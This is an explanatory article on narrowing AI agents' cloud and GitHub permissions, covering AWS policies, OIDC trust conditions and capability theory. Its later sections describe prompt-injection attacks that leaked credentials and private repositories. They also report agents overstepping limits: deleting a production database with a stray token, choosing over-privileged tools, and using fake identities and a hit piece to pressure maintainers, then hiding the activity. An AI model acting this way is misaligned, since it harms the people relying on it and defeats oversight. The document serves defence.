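AWS refuses every request from a role unless a policy allows it. Permissions usually come from the role's own permissions policy, and two other kinds of policy can restrict them. A permissions boundary sets the maximum for one role or user. A service control policy (SCP), which a company's central administrators manage, sets the maximum for a whole AWS account.

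A permissions boundary limits what an AWS user can do but doesn't grant any access. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her permissions policy allows only creating users. The boundary and the policy have no actions in common, so Shirley can't do anything.

In general, AWS allows an action only if the role's permissions policy, its permissions boundary and the account's service control policy (SCP) all allow it and no policy explicitly denies it. If the role has no boundary or the account has no SCP, AWS skips that check.

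Suppose the agent's role is called `release-reader`. Its permissions policy should let it read files in a storage area (AWS calls these "buckets") named `release-logs`. An administrator in a hurry has also attached a ready-made policy that allows every storage action. The boundary allows reading stored files and nothing else. The SCP allows all storage actions. The agent makes two requests, one to read a log and one to replace a file in `live-site`, the bucket that holds the company's website:

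| Check | Read a file in `release-logs` | Replace a file in `live-site` |
|---|---|---|
| Does any policy explicitly deny it? | No | No |
| Does the SCP allow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the permissions policy allow it? | Yes | Yes, by mistake |
| Does the boundary allow it? | Yes | No |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The boundary has turned a dangerous mistake into a harmless one. Without it, the agent could have replaced the company's website.

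#### Policies attached to the resource

A bucket can have a policy too, which AWS calls a resource-based policy. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, if the role and the bucket are in the same account, permission from either one's policy is normally enough for access. Someone who reads only the policies attached to `release-reader` therefore can't be sure what the agent can do.

The bucket's policy can also get around the boundary, depending on how it identifies the agent. Suppose somebody adds a policy to `live-site` that lets the agent replace files:

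- If the policy names the role `release-reader`, the boundary still applies and AWS refuses the request.
- If the policy names one session of that role, such as `release-reader/task-12`, AWS allows the request in that session, even though the boundary doesn't.
- If the agent uses an AWS user with a permanent key and the policy names that user, AWS also allows the request.

According to AWS (2025), if the bucket's policy opens access to everyone and then uses a condition to narrow it to the agent's role, the boundary also has no effect unless a policy explicitly denies the action.

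Leaving an action off a boundary's list is weaker than denying it. The company should add a statement to `release-reader`'s boundary that explicitly denies changing or deleting stored files. AWS would then refuse those requests however the bucket's policy identified the agent. Leaving an action off an SCP is enough to block it, because AWS checks the SCP before the bucket's policy and refuses anything the SCP doesn't allow.

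#### Agents that can create roles

Boundaries matter more for an agent that sets up infrastructure, because it may need to create roles for the software it installs. If nothing limits the roles it can create, the agent could create one with full access to the account and then assume it.

AWS's documentation describes how to avoid the same problem with people. An administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users, but only if each new user has a boundary that she wrote. If Zhang forgets to add the boundary, AWS refuses to create the user, and he can't edit or remove it. The example includes a warning that, because María's boundary allows access to storage, Zhang can create a user who can read files that he can't. If the company lets an agent create roles this way, it should assume that the agent can do anything the boundary allows.

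Boundaries and SCPs change rarely. To narrow access for a single task, the program that fetches the agent's credentials can attach a "session policy", such as one that restricts the session to the logs from last night's release. A session policy can only reduce what the role's own policy allows, so it suits Parkinson and colleagues' proposal to combine a lasting identity with temporary permissions.

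### How a release workflow gets into the cloud

The release workflow needs much more power than the agent, since it has to replace the running software. Companies used to do this by storing a permanent AWS key among the repository's secrets. A newer method uses OpenID Connect, the standard for proving identity that South and colleagues built on, and GitHub never has to store an AWS key:

1. An administrator sets AWS up to accept identity tokens signed by GitHub, and creates a role called `releaser` with a trust policy.
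2. When a release starts, the job asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow file must give the job a permission called `id-token: write`. Despite its name, GitHub explains, this permission doesn't let the job change anything.
3. GitHub creates and signs a token that describes the job, including its repository, its branch and the account that started it. A sample in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* expires after five minutes.
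4. The job sends the token to AWS and asks for the `releaser` role.
5. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the conditions in the role's trust policy.
6. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for `releaser`.

Google Cloud and Azure accept GitHub's tokens in much the same way. (The GITHUB_TOKEN that each job receives is separate and only works on GitHub.)

GitHub will sign a token for any workflow with the right permission, including a stranger's, so the signature proves only that the token came from GitHub. The conditions in the trust policy have to specify which jobs are allowed to release software.

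Most conditions test the token's "subject", a line of text that identifies the job. If the company's organisation is called `example-co`, the subject for a job in deploy can take these forms:

| How the job runs | Subject |
|---|---|
| After a push to main | `repo:example-co/deploy:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| For a pull request | `repo:example-co/deploy:pull_request` |
| In the "production" environment | `repo:example-co/deploy:environment:production` |

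An environment is a named deployment target, and GitHub can restrict which branches may deploy to it. When a job names an environment, GitHub leaves the branch out of the subject of the job's OIDC token.

### When write access to a repository becomes write access to the cloud

An asterisk in a condition matches any text at that point, so `repo:example-co/*` accepts jobs from every repository the company owns, including `notes`.

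Suppose the trust policy for `releaser` has that condition, and the agent's token for the notes repository lets it edit workflow files. A prompt injection on a web page causes the agent to add a workflow to notes. The workflow gets an identity token from GitHub and uses it to request the `releaser` role from AWS. The token correctly identifies the job as coming from notes, and AWS accepts it because notes belongs to `example-co`. The agent can now replace or delete the company's software without a stolen password or write access to the deploy repository.

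The narrower condition `repo:example-co/deploy:*` excludes notes but accepts every branch of deploy. An agent with the write role in deploy could push a new branch containing a workflow that takes on `releaser`, and the workflow could run before anyone reviewed it. This condition would make the mistake described earlier, in which an administrator added the agent to the release team, far more serious once the agent had a token that allowed pushing.

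The company should stop the agent from editing workflow files, which closes the most direct route to `releaser`. But if an existing workflow takes on `releaser` and then runs `release.sh` from whichever branch someone has pushed, the agent could still use `releaser`'s permissions by editing that script.

Loose conditions are easy to create. When an administrator sets up a role for GitHub in AWS's web console, AWS requires only the organisation's name. If she leaves the repository and branch blank, AWS fills in asterisks. Jones writes in *AWS STS Finally Lets You Write Trust Policies That Actually Mean Something* that "we all did" the repository-wide version.

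AWS rejects a new trust policy for GitHub if the subject condition is missing or is only an asterisk, since such a policy would let a workflow from any organisation on GitHub take on the role. But it accepts `repo:example-co/*`. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS doesn't recheck old trust policies until somebody edits them, so a company should review any role it set up years ago.

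#### The condition for deploy

Only a job from deploy's main branch, running in the production environment, should get the `releaser` role. Until this year, AWS couldn't check both the branch and the environment directly. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that the subject contains one or the other, so many people used an asterisk instead. In February, AWS (2026) announced that trust policies could also test selected other parts of GitHub's token. (GitHub's guide to AWS still states that this is impossible.) The trust policy for `releaser` can now require all three of these values:

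| Part of the token | Required value | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | GitHub issued the token for use with AWS |
| `sub` | `repo:example-co@123456/deploy@456789:environment:production` | The job belongs to deploy and runs in the production environment |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The job runs on the main branch |

In the policy, each name in the left column follows the prefix `token.actions.githubusercontent.com:`, and all three go under `StringEquals`. This requires an exact match, so an asterisk would be treated as an ordinary character.

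The company should also restrict the production environment to main in GitHub's settings. With neither this restriction nor the `ref` line, anyone who could push a workflow to deploy could name `production` as its environment and get the role.

The numbers after the @ signs are permanent IDs for the organisation and the repository. Without them, the subject contains only names, which can change hands. If the company gave up the name `example-co`, a stranger could register it, create a repository called deploy and produce tokens with the same subject. GitHub (2026) adds the IDs automatically for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. The deploy repository is older, so the company has to turn them on.

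It should update the trust policy at the same time, or releases will fail because the two formats don't match. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* gives the ministry's teams a similar warning about Azure. A condition that checks IDs can still be broad. Microsoft's example in *Workload Identities Github Immutable Subjects* (2026) checks the IDs but puts an asterisk after them, so it accepts any branch.

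The condition controls who can use the `releaser` role, and the permissions policy controls what the role can do. If a release only replaces the company's website and server software, the policy shouldn't allow the role to delete the customer database.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, has confirmed that an agent sent the deletion request and what kind of token it used. Most of what is known about the agent's task comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

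Crane says the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. He writes that it ran into an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk. A summary of his account on bubbles.town describes the obstacle as a credential mismatch and adds that the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The deleted volume belonged to production, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane as saying the deletion took nine seconds. As his title suggests, he also published the agent's explanation of its actions, but a language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

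Crane says PocketOS created the token to manage custom domains, the web addresses that customers use. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also writes that the token covered everything in the user's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

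One commenter on Hacker News objected that a person had created the token and saved it where the agent could read it. That is fair, but a narrower token might not have protected the database. Abdelwahab describes tokens that limit where someone can act, but he doesn't mention any limit on which actions they allow. If PocketOS needed to manage addresses in production, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the database there. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed them for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

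The two sides differ more about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the latest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway did recover the data, but a backup that PocketOS couldn't see or restore itself was little help while its customers were waiting.

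Before the incident, someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent through the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The delay would probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a token that is too powerful.

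Giving the agent its own identity wouldn't have prevented the deletion either, if the agent could still read that file. Railway would have applied the domain token's permissions no matter how carefully PocketOS had limited the agent's own account.

On AWS, the engineer's company could write a service control policy (SCP) that denies database deletion in the production account to every role except one, which administrators use only to delete databases. AWS would then refuse the deletion even if the agent found the engineer's everyday credentials on her laptop.

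## How an agent can affect a repository it may only read

Roles, rulesets and cloud policies limit what each principal does directly. The agent has almost no direct power over deploy, but the people and programs with that power often read what the agent writes. For example, a service control policy that blocks deletion can't stop the agent from telling an administrator that the production database is an old test copy, and the administrator might then delete it.

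### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on how separately written programs can cooperate safely, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is a direct right of access, while authority is the ability to cause effects, either by using a permission or by interacting with other programs in permitted ways (definitions as summarised in Aarhus University lecture slides, 2023).

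Miller uses "authority" to mean anything a principal can bring about, whether or not anyone meant to allow it, rather than the ordinary sense of a right to do something. This includes indirect influence, which is what the principal can bring about through other people or programs.

The engineer's agent can only read the deploy repository, but it can influence it indirectly, because she may edit a workflow after the agent explains why a release failed. She set up the agent partly for this purpose, so she should find out how its output leads to changes in deploy and who checks it along the way, rather than try to eliminate its influence.

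### The confused deputy

The contractor who learned about deploy by asking the agent took advantage of a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers.

The company had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

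Each permission made sense by itself. The user was allowed to run the compiler and name a file, and the compiler needed to write in the directory. But the compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request. In Miller's terms, the user had authority over the billing file without permission to change it.

Hardy's solution was the "capability", which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just a name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so couldn't have passed one on. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by Semgrep, which sells security software, recommends capabilities for AI agents too.

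GitHub's user access tokens provide some of the same protection when the agent works for the contractor. They don't help when the agent works for the engineer and reads an issue that a stranger wrote, because the agent then has the engineer's permissions.

### Predicting whether a permission will spread

The company might first ask the narrower question of whether the agent's account could ever get write access to deploy. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a system as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each resource and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. One command might let a repository's administrator add "write" to another account's cell for that repository. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that didn't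 have it.

They proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. If commands can create new principals and resources, the table can grow without limit and simulate any computer program, with the right appearing only if the program finishes. An algorithm that always answered the question could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

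A company may still be able to work out who can push to deploy. The proof covers every possible set of commands, including some that nobody would use to manage a repository, and a particular system may be easy to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that an algorithm can always find the answer if commands can't create anything, or if each command makes only one elementary change. For deploy, the company can look up the current roles and then list everyone who can grant new ones, including through teams and the base permission.

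The bigger limitation is that the question covers only rights. Even if the company proved that the agent would never get write access to deploy, the engineer could still merge a harmful change that the agent proposed.

Authority is harder to analyse than permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both and several kinds of limits on them, including "topological" and "behavioral" ones. Roughly, a topological limit depends on which programs can reach which others, and a behavioural limit also depends on what those programs will do. An engineer can often predict what a script will do by reading it, but she can't predict a language model nearly as well, so it is safer to rely on topological limits alone. If an agent reads text from strangers, she should assume that a stranger could get it to do anything its permissions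 allow.

### "The agent has read access only"

Suppose a manager approves the engineer's agent because "it has read access only, so it can't change or harm anything". This argument needs three premises:

- The agent can only read.
- An agent that can't change a repository can't cause it to change.
- An agent can't do harm without changing something.

On GitHub, an agent with read access can usually do more than read. The read role lets an account comment, open issues and propose changes. A restricted token can remove those abilities, but an agent that can only read the deploy repository can often write elsewhere, as the engineer's agent can by pushing to the notes repository.

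An agent with read-only access to a repository can still cause changes to it. People can merge the agent's proposals, other agents can act on its issues and comments, and its pull requests can start workflows that have more access than it does. The agent can also do harm without changing the repository, by reading private material and publishing it elsewhere.

### Proposals that people merge

When an agent with read access opens a pull request, the repository's safety depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer reads only the agent's description of the change, the agent has more influence over what gets deployed than read access alone would give it.

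The agent can also describe a fix in an issue and leave the engineer to type it in, which can lead to a better review. If deploy requires one approval and the agent opens the pull request, the engineer can approve it alone. If she copies the fix into her own pull request, GitHub treats her as the author, so her colleague has to approve it. But nothing on GitHub then shows that an agent wrote the fix unless she mentions it.

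A pull request can have effects even if nobody merges it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model told to post its results only to Slack opened a public pull request, and that other people used its method before OpenAI closed the request.

### Issues and comments that other agents act on

Many repositories now have an agent that answers issues or writes fixes. Anyone who can post an issue can therefore give the agent text to read, and the agent may have permissions that person lacks.

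In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on an AI bot in a public fork of a large documentation project. The bot tried to resolve each issue that someone opened, and it could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Somebody posted an issue that looked like a feature request, and the bot opened a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation page. If the change had gone live, the code could have stolen the login sessions of people who visited the page. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to practise.

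The attacker didn't need write access to get malicious code into a pull request under the bot's name. Somebody still had to merge the pull request, but Microsoft notes that an automated process could have done that. If the project had let a second AI tool approve documentation changes, the code might have reached readers without a human looking at it.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that addresses this for GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An administrator can set a minimum level of trust for what an agent reads. "Merged" content ranks highest, followed by "approved" content from owners, members and collaborators. Content from other contributors, newcomers and blocked users ranks lower. A public project that sets the minimum at "approved" can keep strangers' issues away from its agent.

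The setting is less useful in a private repository such as deploy, because GitHub counts everything there as approved. The engineer's agent could read a malicious web page and repeat its instructions in an issue in deploy. Another agent there would then receive the text as approved content, even though a stranger wrote it. The company could accept only merged content, but then the second agent couldn't answer new issues. Blocking the first agent's account would be more practical.

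### Pull requests that start workflows with more access

A workflow may have passwords or keys that the person opening a pull request lacks, so GitHub doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks by default. The `pull_request_target` trigger can lift this protection, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of a post by the security engineer Aonan Guan. The trigger is useful for jobs such as labelling, but a workflow that uses it shouldn't run the pull request's code or pass its text to an agent that can reach secrets.

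In his post, Guan describes an attack he calls "Comment and Control", which he tested with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three read text that outsiders can write, such as a pull request title or an issue comment, and could run commands in an environment that contained credentials. The researchers got each agent to reveal credentials through GitHub. With Anthropic's and Google's tools, the attack could start automatically once the text was posted, but someone at the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot.

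The companies responded differently:

- Anthropic rated the problem critical, blocked one command and expanded its warnings. It said the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
- Google added instructions to the text that tells the model how to behave.
- GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

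After these responses, the agents still read outsiders' text in the same environment as the credentials. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work on Anthropic's tool with different wording, though he hadn't tried a full bypass. A better fix would have been to give a security reviewer only the tools it needs to review code.

Microsoft found a related problem in Claude Code Action, another Anthropic tool that runs in workflows. Anthropic had protected secrets from the commands the agent ran, but not from its file-reading tool. In a test, Microsoft's researchers got the agent to reveal the key it used to access Anthropic's models. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked the relevant files six days later. The agent could leak the key without changing any code, as long as it could read a file and had somewhere to put the result.

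A company can test its own workflows for such problems, preferably without using real secrets. *GitInject* (2026) presents an open-source framework that creates temporary repositories and runs real GitHub workflows in them. This should be more realistic than simulating an agent's tools, because the outcome depends on the workflow's actual permissions.

### Private content published elsewhere

A repository's permissions control who can read its contents there, but not where an agent sends those contents after reading them. Two demonstrations show how an agent with read access can leak what it reads.

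*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack through GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets AI agents work with GitHub using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a public repository and several private ones, then posted a malicious issue in the public one. When the researchers asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and opened a public pull request containing details from them, including the test user's salary and plans to move to South America.

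The agent could read strangers' text, access private repositories and post in public. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it could do all three because the server worked through the user's account. Claude's desktop app asked for confirmation before each action by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

Invariant Labs didn't report any change by GitHub, and argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, since the server's code wasn't at fault. It recommended giving agents access to only the repositories they need, and limiting each session to one repository. Invariant Labs sells software that can enforce the one-repository limit, but the limit would have prevented this leak whoever enforced it. It would also inconvenience the engineer, whose agent often has to read the library and deploy repositories together to explain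 a failed release.

The second demonstration is closer to the manager's idea of a read-only agent. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a problem, which it called GitLost, in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow Noma tested read the issue and posted a comment in reply. According to SecurityWeek, the workflow could also read the organisation's public and private repositories. Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public repository, and the agent published private content in its comment.

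Noma's Sasi Levi says in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the attacker didn't need stolen credentials or write access to anything private. The agent read files it was allowed to read and posted the kind of comment the workflow was supposed to post, so it didn't need write access to the private repository either.

Reports disagree about how serious this was. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it critical, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. The second description seems fairer to GitHub. A workflow's standard token can't read other private repositories, so somebody presumably gave this workflow broader access. But people will do that whenever a task involves several repositories,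 and the danger of a public comment isn't obvious.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the problem had no fix in code and that GitHub hadn't documented it. An administrator can still prevent this leak by limiting the workflow to one repository. If a stranger wrote the issue, GitHub's trust filter would also have hidden it, as long as the filter accepted only approved content.

#### Separating dangerous combinations

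In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls the combination in both demonstrations the "lethal trifecta": private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Microsoft recommends a similar "Rule of Two" for AI workflows. A workflow should do at most two of these three things: process untrusted text, reach sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate externally.

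The engineer's agent breaks this rule if it reads web pages while it has access to deploy and can push to notes. She could split the work between two agents, one to read the web and one to read deploy. But if the first agent saves its findings in notes and the second reads them, malicious instructions can travel from the web to the second agent. The agents would need separate notes, or the engineer would have to check what passes between them.

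### Pressure on maintainers

An agent that can't merge its own code may try to influence the person who can. In February 2026, an agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a blog post attacking him and linked to it in a comment on the pull request, telling him, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

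In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the agent's pull request. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had written up the issue so that a beginner could learn by fixing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making. The agent's post attacking him didn't get the code merged, but Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent. His estimate isn't a proper survey, but it suggests the post did some damage to his reputation.

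The pull request and the reply are public, but it is less certain that the agent decided on its own to attack Shambaugh. Willison found this plausible but noted that a person could easily have told it to. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said he neither asked for the post nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent instructions such as "Don't stand down", and he left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh believes him, but nobody seems to have independently confirmed his account.

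The operator had followed some of the usual advice by giving his agent its own accounts and running it on an isolated virtual machine. These measures protected his files and passwords but didn't protect Shambaugh. Nothing on the agent's separate account identified the operator as the person responsible.

A more serious case occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 attempts by agents to solve cybersecurity challenges. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the public internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

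In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, opened a pull request and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. According to an AISI passage quoted by Willison, a second account posed as another person and endorsed the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to merge the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

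Most of this account comes from AISI, which declined an interview with Scientific American. AISI plans an independent review and says GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke GitHub's terms of service. The incident is good evidence that an agent can do this, but poor evidence of how often agents would in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

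Both cases weaken the idea that human review makes an agent's proposals safe. Requiring two approvals helps against fake endorsements, because GitHub doesn't count approvals from accounts without write access. But a maintainer may still be swayed by apparent support from several users, or may give in to avoid a public argument.

### Routes from the agent to deploy

Suppose the engineer's agent can read deploy, push to notes and propose changes to library from its own branches. It can also open issues in deploy. The company can close most of its routes to deploy, though closing some of them makes the agent less useful:

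| How the agent could affect deploy | Setting that closes the route |
|---|---|
| Somebody merges its pull request | Ban forks of deploy and keep the agent's read role, so that it can't submit a finished change |
| Another agent in deploy acts on its issue or comment | Block the agent's account in that agent's trust filter, or remove its permission to post in deploy |
| Its pull request starts a workflow with secrets | Don't give secrets to pull requests from forks, and don't use `pull_request_target` in deploy |
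| Its change to library goes out with the next release | Fix the exact version of library that deploy uses |
| A release script reads a file from notes | Remove the script's access to notes |
| A workflow in notes gets permission to release software | Require the exact repository, environment and branch in the cloud role's trust policy |
| It publishes deploy's private files | Remove its access to public repositories, and restrict its internet access |
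| The engineer follows its advice | None |
| The engineer's colleague approves a change under pressure | None |

An agent's ability to affect deploy through library is easy to miss. The engineer is one of library's maintainers, so she can approve her agent's ordinary changes there by herself. If deploy automatically uses the newest version of library, she and her agent can change what customers receive without her colleague's approval, even if deploy's own rules require it. If deploy specifies an exact version instead, every update needs a pull request there, and the colleague can ask what has changed. This extra step achieves little unless he looks at the new code in library as well as the new version number.

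By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from workflows on pull requests from forks. But the company banned forks and gave the agent the write role in the library repository so that it could use branches there instead. Workflows on pull requests from those branches can receive the repository's secrets. The tests run code that the agent has written, so the company should keep passwords and keys out of the test workflow.

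Notes can also become part of the release process without anyone planning it. The agent might keep a list of known faults there, and a developer might write a release script that skips any test on the list. The agent would then decide which tests a release has to pass, even though it still has only the read role in deploy. The developer should keep the list in deploy, where a person has to approve changes.

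Internet restrictions need similar care, because a permitted site, such as GitHub, can be public. If the agent finds another account's token, it may be able to publish deploy's files there. The company should keep other tokens out of the agent's reach, and keep passwords out of deploy's files so that a leak would do less damage.

No setting can stop the engineer from following bad advice. Suppose a release fails because a password has expired, but the agent wrongly blames a security check and suggests removing it. The engineer removes the check in her own pull request, and her colleague approves it after reading the agent's explanation. GitHub records a change by one authorised person and an approval by another, but both relied on the agent's wrong diagnosis. The colleague would be more likely to catch the mistake if he read the log of the failed release before the agent's explanation.

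## Why agents hold more access than they need, and how to narrow it

An engineer can control how much access an agent has when it gets something wrong. Agents end up with too much access because people grant too much at the start, nobody removes it when the task ends, or the agent chooses a more powerful tool or credential than the task requires. Better administration can fix the first two problems. The third depends partly on the model, although the agent can only choose from the tools and credentials people have left available to it.

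### Access that is too broad or lasts too long

People gave software too much access long before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed.

Broad grants are more tempting with agents because it is unclear what access each task will need. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials during setup. These credentials cover every tool the agent's role might need, and the agent holds all of them during every task.

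Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes a 2026 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. The survey found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access, which continues after the task ends. At about four in ten organisations, agents reach data that no one has approved. Across the survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as people had approved.

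1Password sells credential management and is building a product that ties each credential to a specific agent and the person who authorised it, so alarming numbers are good for its business. It is also unclear how respondents could know how much data their agents had touched, especially at companies that barely log what agents do. Of the developers who use agents, 33% said their company had experienced a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too much access, but those identities include ordinary scripts, so agents may not have been involved in all the incidents. The 40% figure is probably the most reliable, because developers were describing something they do themselves.

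Suppose that in March the engineer lets her agent push to library for one repair, then forgets to revoke the access. By June the agent mostly summarises web pages, any of which could contain a malicious instruction, and it can still push. GitHub has checked every request correctly, but the agent has more access than it needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each request correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts.

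### Choosing a tool that is too powerful

At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested a simpler version of that choice. Each of their 544 scenarios gives a model a task, up to five turns, and six tools. Three of the tools are ordinary, and three have more power than the task needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval. Any of them can complete the task. The powerful tools always work, but the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the model has to call the same tool again for it to work.

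In one scenario, a small model called Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary tool returned an error message that the service was momentarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The model used an administrator's tool instead, which enrolled the student and bypassed the usual checks.

The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models, including seven of the original eleven:

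| Model | Over-privileged choices, original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Llama's result changed a lot in the repeat, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The other six models stayed in the same order, so their ranking seems more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

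Most of these choices were reactions to errors. When nothing failed, two small Qwen models in the repeat study used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. In the original study, GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and switched after trying two in 35 scenarios. An engineer who tests an agent when everything is working may therefore see no problem.

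Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably make it less likely to choose more access than it needs. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success when they trained models specifically to avoid over-privileged choices. Qwen3-8B still made them in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, with little loss on tests of general ability.

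The tools and errors in both studies were simulated, and every ordinary tool failed the first time, which is more failure than most agents encounter. Neither study tested whether the model would use a stray credential left in a file. Newer models may also behave differently, since the repeat tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 although Claude Sonnet 5.5 was already available. The results give good reason to plan for this failure, but they don't reliably estimate how often it happens at work.

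### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

Perhaps models would choose better if they knew how much power each tool had. In the October experiment, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". They also tried an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a more powerful one. This table shows how often models completed the task without using a powerful tool at all:

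| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
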